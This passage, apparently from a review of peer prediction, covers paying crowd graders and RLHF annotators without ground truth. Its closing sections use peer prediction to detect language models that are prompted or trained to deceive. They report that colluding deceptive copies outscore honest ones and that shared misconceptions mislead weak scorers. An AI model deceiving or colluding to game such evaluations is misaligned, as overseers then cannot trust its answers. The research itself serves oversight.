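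Unlike CA, none of the four rules scores several tasks together. With these sweets, honest players would match 63% of the time within a round and 50.5% of the time across rounds. CA would therefore pay them 0.125 on average, and it would pay nothing to a group that always claims M&M's. It is not known whether real players would discover such a small advantage.

Boi Faltings, Pearl Pu and Bao Duy Tran had a more encouraging result in 2014. Simple payment rules increased crowd workers' effort, and the workers didn't seem to coordinate on uninformed answers. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that the task's many possible answers made coordination harder. That seems plausible, since a slight difference between two answers was enough for many of Gao's groups to coordinate.

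Goran Radanović, Faltings and Jurca tested peer prediction in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. As Burrell and Schoenebeck report, students earned extra credit for grading quizzes. Those rewarded by a peer prediction rule graded more accurately than those rewarded by simpler schemes. The experiment didn't establish whether they worked harder or just reported less strategically.

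### Forecasts that can be checked later

With short-term forecasts, researchers can pay people by peer prediction and then check their accuracy. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, followed 891 Mechanical Turk workers for a week in October 2018. The workers gave probabilities for 18 events, such as whether bitcoin would rise above $6,500 on the last day, and could update them at any time. There were four groups:

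- The first group earned money for accuracy once the outcomes were known.
- The second earned a CA payment every day.
- The third earned both, at half the usual rate.
- The fourth earned money for accuracy and learned each day which quarter of the group their CA score put them in.

Mandal and colleagues set all four schemes to pay an average of four cents per question per day. To apply CA to probabilities, they sorted the forecasts into ten bands and took the signs of the correlations from an earlier forecasting project. They averaged each score over 100 peers to reduce the effect of luck.

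The two groups with daily CA payments returned more often, made more updates and changed their forecasts by more than the group paid only for accuracy. Daily payments might have had this effect under any formula, and no group received a daily flat fee for comparison. The group that saw only its rankings returned less often than the accuracy-only group. Among the 75 most active workers in each group, those who saw rankings made more and larger updates than those paid only for accuracy. This comparison favours the ranking group because it was the largest, so its top 75 were a smaller share of the group (32%, compared with 36% of the accuracy-only group).

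The extra activity didn't make the forecasts more accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the groups' average final scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.726, with no significant difference between them. When Mandal and colleagues combined the forecasts within each group, the two groups without CA payments did better on easy questions and on questions where news kept arriving. Some of these differences were significant, depending on how the forecasts were combined. The researchers expect rankings to help in longer projects, but a week was too short to test this.

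Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a more promising experiment by Karger and colleagues. They gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and paid some of them for predicting what a team of expert forecasters would say. The people paid this way were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive for accuracy, and not significantly less accurate than those paid according to the real outcomes. But Lehmann points out that participants may have treated the experts' answers as a close substitute for the truth. They would have less reason to do so with ordinary peers.

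### When graders agree on the wrong thing

Graders could base their marks on an essay's length instead of its quality. Length takes seconds to check and leaves little room for disagreement, so a rule that pays for correlation between graders' marks may reward this unintended signal more than careful reading.

Shnayder and colleagues give a condition under which CA avoids this problem. Graders have no reason to switch if honest reports based on the intended signal earn more than the best possible payment from any other signal. The best possible payment from a signal is the sum of the positive entries in that signal's Delta matrix.

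The condition is hard to meet. In the earlier three-grade example, honest graders earned 0.26 under CA. If half the essays are long and all graders mark long essays "high" and short ones "low", they always agree on the same essay and agree half the time on different essays, so they earn 0.50. If only one essay in ten were long, they would earn 0.18, less than for honest grading. In this example, grading by any feature that everyone can see pays more than honest grading if the feature splits the essays more evenly than about 15 to 85. Raising the payments would only widen the gap. A single grader wouldn't gain by switching to grading by length unless length predicted her peers' marks well, but a whole class could gradually start doing so without explicitly agreeing to.

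Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown proposed in 2016 that staff instead check a random fraction of the reports against ground truth. In their model, adding peer prediction to these spot checks increased the number of checks needed. To see how this can happen in the same example, suppose that a careful mark earns one point more than a length-based mark when staff check the essay, and that the effort of careful reading is as bad for the grader as losing 0.1 points.

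If graders receive a flat fee for each unchecked essay, honest grading by everyone pays better than marking by length once staff check more than 10% of essays. If graders receive CA payments for unchecked essays instead, honest graders also lose 0.24 points on each one (earning 0.26 rather than 0.50), so staff must check more than 27%. For ten thousand essays, this raises the minimum number of checks from about 1,000 to about 2,700.

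Spot checks need someone whose judgement can serve as ground truth. Course staff can provide this for a sample of essays, but nobody can verify a diner's personal taste. Lehmann advises against peer prediction wherever reports can be verified, because an honest report is then the best choice whatever other people do. In principle, even a small chance of verification is enough if the reward justifies the effort.

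### From experiments to use

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found "limited and generally weak" evidence that they make people more truthful. He concludes that they can't yet be recommended for use in science, policy or business. He attributes much of the problem to complexity, since most of the mechanisms are hard to explain to participants, and suggests developing simpler ones.

A simple game may not be enough to elicit truthful reports, however. In the trick-or-treat experiment, 79% of the people who attempted a quiz on the rules passed, and many players said the game was easy to understand. They understood it well enough to discover that everyone could earn more by claiming M&M's. With CA, Mandal and colleagues instead let workers change a forecast on screen to see how their bonus would change, without showing them the formula.

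When Shnayder and colleagues published their simulations in 2016, MOOC platforms didn't score students on the quality of their marking. At most, platforms required students to mark other people's work before seeing feedback on their own. None of these studies reports that a course platform has adopted CA.

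## Collecting human comparisons and evaluating AI outputs

Companies that train language models ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Like essay graders, these annotators can click without reading, and the company has no answer key to check them against because their preferences are what it wants to learn.

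Correlated Agreement (CA) requires independent tasks, so it is poorly suited to collecting comparisons, which are linked. For example, anyone who knows that people prefer answer A to C, and C to B, can guess that they also prefer A to B. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment on this link.

### Paying for a single comparison

The payment depends on the choices of three annotators, who each compare one pair. Alice compares a with b, Bob compares c with b, and Carol compares c with a. If Alice prefers a, a is probably good and b is probably poor. She should therefore expect Bob to choose c, the first item in his pair, and Carol to choose a, the second item in hers. Alice earns 2 points if she and Bob choose items in the same position (both first or both second), and loses 2 if she and Carol do. This is Dasgupta and Ghosh's bonus and penalty, with related comparisons in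 place of independent tasks.

Suppose the true ranking is random, everyone sees it without error, and Alice sees that a is better than b. The third item is then equally likely to be in any of three places:

| Place of c | Bob chooses | Carol chooses | Alice earns if honest | Alice earns if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | c (first) | c (first) | 0 | 0 |
| **Middle** | c (first) | a (second) | +2 | −2 |
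| **Bottom** | b (second) | a (second) | 0 | 0 |

An annotator earns 2/3 on average by being honest and −2/3 by lying. If each annotator judges her pair correctly 80% of the time, being honest still earns her 0.24. If everyone always chooses the first item, the bonus and the penalty cancel and they earn nothing. Alice loses points only when the three choices contradict each other, such as a over b, b over c and c over a.

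The guarantee requires strong stochastic transitivity. If annotators prefer a to b 60% of the time and b to c 70% of the time, they must prefer a to c more than 70% of the time. Several standard models of comparison meet this condition, including the Bradley–Terry model, in which preferences depend on the difference between two items' quality scores. Annotators must also have no reason to favour either item before they look, and their tastes can't differ systematically. Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium under these conditions. Annotators earn more from it than from any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers.

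Tastes would differ systematically in political opinions, or in phones if some buyers want the newest features and others want reliability. An annotator from one group could then earn more by lying if both her peers came from the other group.

A shortcut that all annotators share may be a bigger problem for AI feedback. If they all choose the longer answer, their choices follow a perfectly consistent ranking and they earn the full 2/3, while honest annotators who are right 80% of the time earn 0.24. Length is an unintended signal here, as it was for essay graders under CA.

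Chen and colleagues tested the payment on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They chose women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan and took more than five minutes over their ranking, so that the group would be fairly uniform and the data would fit their assumptions. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive average payment for their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random.

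A second test, with 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, used the same formula but replaced linked comparisons with friendships. Users would earn a bonus for matching a friend on whether they listened to Lady Gaga, and a penalty for matching someone who wasn't a friend. True answers would have earned 0.37 on average, and random ones almost nothing. Neither test shows how people would respond to the payment, because participants gave their answers before anyone calculated it.

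### Paying for whole rankings

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask each annotator to rank several items. She gains a point for each pair of items that a peer puts in the same order and loses a point for each pair the peer reverses. If she ranks four answers A, B, C, D and her peer ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, so she scores 5 − 1 = 4. The mechanism is named after Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are.

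This is output agreement applied to pairs. Unlike output agreement on essay marks, it doesn't favour the more common report, because every order is equally likely before anyone reads the answers. An annotator who finds A better than B therefore has reason to expect her peer will too.

Formally, an annotator must be more likely to perceive a ranking with any two items in their true order than the same ranking with those two items swapped. Annotators can differ in accuracy. Their impressions can also be much finer than a ranking conveys, because a ranking has no cut-offs that could shift, as the cut-offs between grades did.

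Most guarantees in peer prediction concern an annotator's average score, which is all that matters if the annotator's satisfaction rises in proportion to their score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that many rewards don't work this way. For example, a platform may pay a bonus only for scores above a threshold, and students care about letter grades.

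CA can then reward lying. Suppose Alice and Bob mark the same two essays, and each essay serves once as the bonus task and once as the penalty task. If Alice gives both essays the same mark, her bonuses and penalties always cancel, so she can't get a positive score by truthfully marking both "good." If the staff reward only positive scores, she does better to mark one essay "bad" and hope that Bob did the same.

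The ranking mechanism has a stronger property called stochastic dominance. If an annotator's peers are honest, she is at least as likely to reach any given score by reporting honestly as by reporting dishonestly. Honesty is therefore best for anyone who prefers a higher score, including a risk-averse annotator who would accept lower average pay to avoid a bad result. The proof starts with a false ranking and repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison, and peers are more likely to agree with the corrected order, so no swap makes a high score less likely.

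This guarantee assumes that only one annotator deviates. If everyone agrees to rank the answers in the order they appear on screen, they match on every pair and earn the maximum without reading anything. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers separately for each annotator and rephrasing them. Following the screen order then gives each annotator a random ranking of the actual answers, so their rankings match no more often than chance. Chen and colleagues proved that if annotators can't coordinate on the items' labels, no joint strategy pays more than honesty, and only reversing every ranking pays as much.

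Shuffling doesn't hide the properties of the answers themselves. Annotators could still rank answers by length, and conference reviewers could rank papers by the authors' institutions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism wouldn't work as well in such cases. Rephrasing the answers could even out their lengths, but it could also remove differences in style the company wants people to judge.

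In simulations with 25 annotators and 30 items, honest rankings were at least as likely as random ones to reach any given score. With real sushi rankings, this held for many scores but not all. Chen and colleagues also measured how sharply an annotator's average payment falls as her judgement gets noisier, relative to the random variation in her payment. As the number of items grew, their mechanism did better on this measure than the alternatives they tried, including DMI and a version of the bonus-penalty payment. However, it requires at least two annotators to rank the same pair, which the bonus-penalty payment doesn't.

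### Annotators who copy a language model

An annotator can also avoid the work by pasting each question into a chatbot. If several people do this, their answers agree closely, and a mechanism that rewards agreement may pay them well. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), who are outside Harvard at Rutgers and the University of California, Santa Cruz, adapted CA to detect such annotators. The organizer labels the same questions with a language model, then applies CA separately to each group of questions that the model gave the same label.

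Suppose two annotators copy the model exactly. On all the questions where the model prefers the first answer, they do too, so they agree just as often on different questions as on the same question, and their score is zero. Honest annotators score above zero if they notice things that the model's label doesn't capture, because they then agree more often on the same question than on different ones.

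This also means that honest annotators earn nothing for judgements the model would always have made. That suits a company that wants to learn what its models fail to capture about people, but payments would shrink as models became better at predicting human preferences.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. They replaced some real annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen real annotator outscored a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 70% under ordinary CA. For labels of hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

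The method's assumptions held reliably only when the organizer used the same model as the cheating annotators. Even then, some correlation between copied answers remained. The guarantee therefore covers simple cheating, such as copying the model on some questions, but not annotators who blend their own opinion with the model's.

### Scoring a model by what its answers predict

Peer prediction can also score the models themselves. At the University of California, Berkeley, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, developed a method for questions that are too hard for the evaluator to check. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, which can be much weaker, acts as the scorer. It estimates the probability of model t's answer, A_t, before and after reading model s's answer, A_s. Model s then earns

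log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t),

which the evaluator adds up over all the answers and scorers. If reading A_s raises the probability from 2% to 5%, model s earns ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 1%, model s loses 0.69. The idea is that a true and detailed answer helps to predict other answers, including wrong ones, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

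The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. Qiu and colleagues kept the correct answers out of the scoring and used them only to check the results.

For the training test, four copies of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered the questions, one of which was told to deceive. The scorer, SmolLM, had only 135 million parameters. From the scores, Qiu and colleagues built 120,000 pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. They used these pairs to train a Llama model, which they had previously trained on 50,000 deceptive answers, to favour the high-scoring answer. This restored most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training. Training on a model's direct judgements of the answers restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

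Peer prediction was also better than direct judging at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the evaluator was weak. Direct judges did worse than chance on models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked on models more than 100 times larger than the scorer. Most of these tests used models prompted to deceive, but the pattern was similar for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

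The advantage disappears with a stronger evaluator. Qiu and colleagues also calculated how closely each method's scores tracked whether an answer was correct, using models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the scorer or judge | Correlation with correctness: peer prediction | Correlation with correctness: direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| **135 million** | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **360 million** | 0.10 | −0.01 |
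| **0.5 billion** | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| **1 billion** | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **3 billion** | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| **7 billion** | −0.16 | 0.24 |

They suggest that a capable scorer can work out most answers on its own, so it learns little from reading another model's answer. That could explain why the scores become uninformative, but not why wrong answers start to score higher than right ones. An evaluator whose judge is about as capable as the models would do better to ask the judge directly.

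Two other groups use related methods. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues at UCLA and Berkeley (2025) use three models with about 7 billion parameters each to judge whether another model's answers are correct. The judges adjust their verdicts to score higher under DMI, and the majority verdict is final. The method was 71% accurate on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60% for the best alternative. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, it was only 23% accurate, slightly worse than guessing.

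*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025), from Stanford, estimates mutual information, which is how much one output reveals about another. The researchers ask a model whether two outputs, such as two summaries, come from the same source. The score is the share of true pairs the model recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus one, so guessing scores zero. Earlier methods from 2024, such as GPPM and GEM, need the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text, while this method needs only the model's replies. When the researchers altered outputs to fool the evaluator, the method still ranked a pair of faithful outputs above a pair with a problematic one at least 70% of the time. Models that judged quality directly did so 54% to 67% of the time.

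### When models take the place of people

The theorems behind these methods apply to agents that give whatever answers maximise their expected score. Training a model on the score pushes it toward such answers, but the score has no influence on the answers of a model trained differently. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that theory alone suggests their evaluation would work only for models trained on it. Their results with ready-made models are encouraging, but the theorems don't guarantee them.

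Their first theorem also requires every model and scorer to share a common prior. A second theorem replaces this requirement with a large pool whose members' beliefs are drawn independently from the same population. Suppose there are four possible answers, no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of about 2.7, and no two members' estimates differ by more than that factor. The formula then requires about 1,500 models and as many scorers to ensure with 95% probability that no model can gain more than 0.1 on average by deviating. A smaller pool may be enough in practice, but the training test had only four models and one scorer.

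Neither theorem covers collusion. In one test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive copies outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter scorer, honest copies stayed ahead when the group was evenly split, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Copies of a model could coordinate without communicating, because the same training and instructions lead them to similar answers.

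Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, since they are trained on much of the same text. Suppose three of four models repeat a popular misconception and the fourth gives the right answer. After reading the misconception in one answer, the scorer gives it a higher probability in the others, so those three models score higher than the fourth, unless the right answer also helps the scorer predict the misconception. Training on these scores could then teach the fourth model the misconception. Adding more models wouldn't help if they had learned it too.

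Peer elicitation games have the same problem, because judge models that learned from the same faulty data can make the same mistakes even if they process their inputs separately. Chen and colleagues cite this separate processing to justify assuming that the judges' verdicts are independent once the correct answer is fixed.

We have little direct evidence of how much shared errors matter. Zhang and colleagues found that labels from language models usually remained correlated after controlling for another set of model labels, though some of that correlation may reflect real features of the questions. Qiu and colleagues found that a weak scorer could still detect deception among models from three different families, but those models were instructed to lie, so the test didn't cover mistakes they had in common. Their scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general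 knowledge. Common misconceptions could explain the negative correlation, but the study didn't test this.

Qiu and colleagues recommend using some questions with known answers to choose the scorer. Such questions could also show where models share errors, but not whether the models share errors on harder questions that nobody can check.

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from 2023, and three small models from 2024. The judges in the peer elicitation games date from 2023 to early 2025, and most of the models that Qiu and colleagues tested date from 2024. They used their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, only to test whether larger models earn higher scores. The largest model in their main deception tests had 27 billion parameters, so it remains unknown whether a weak scorer could detect deception by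 today's leading models.
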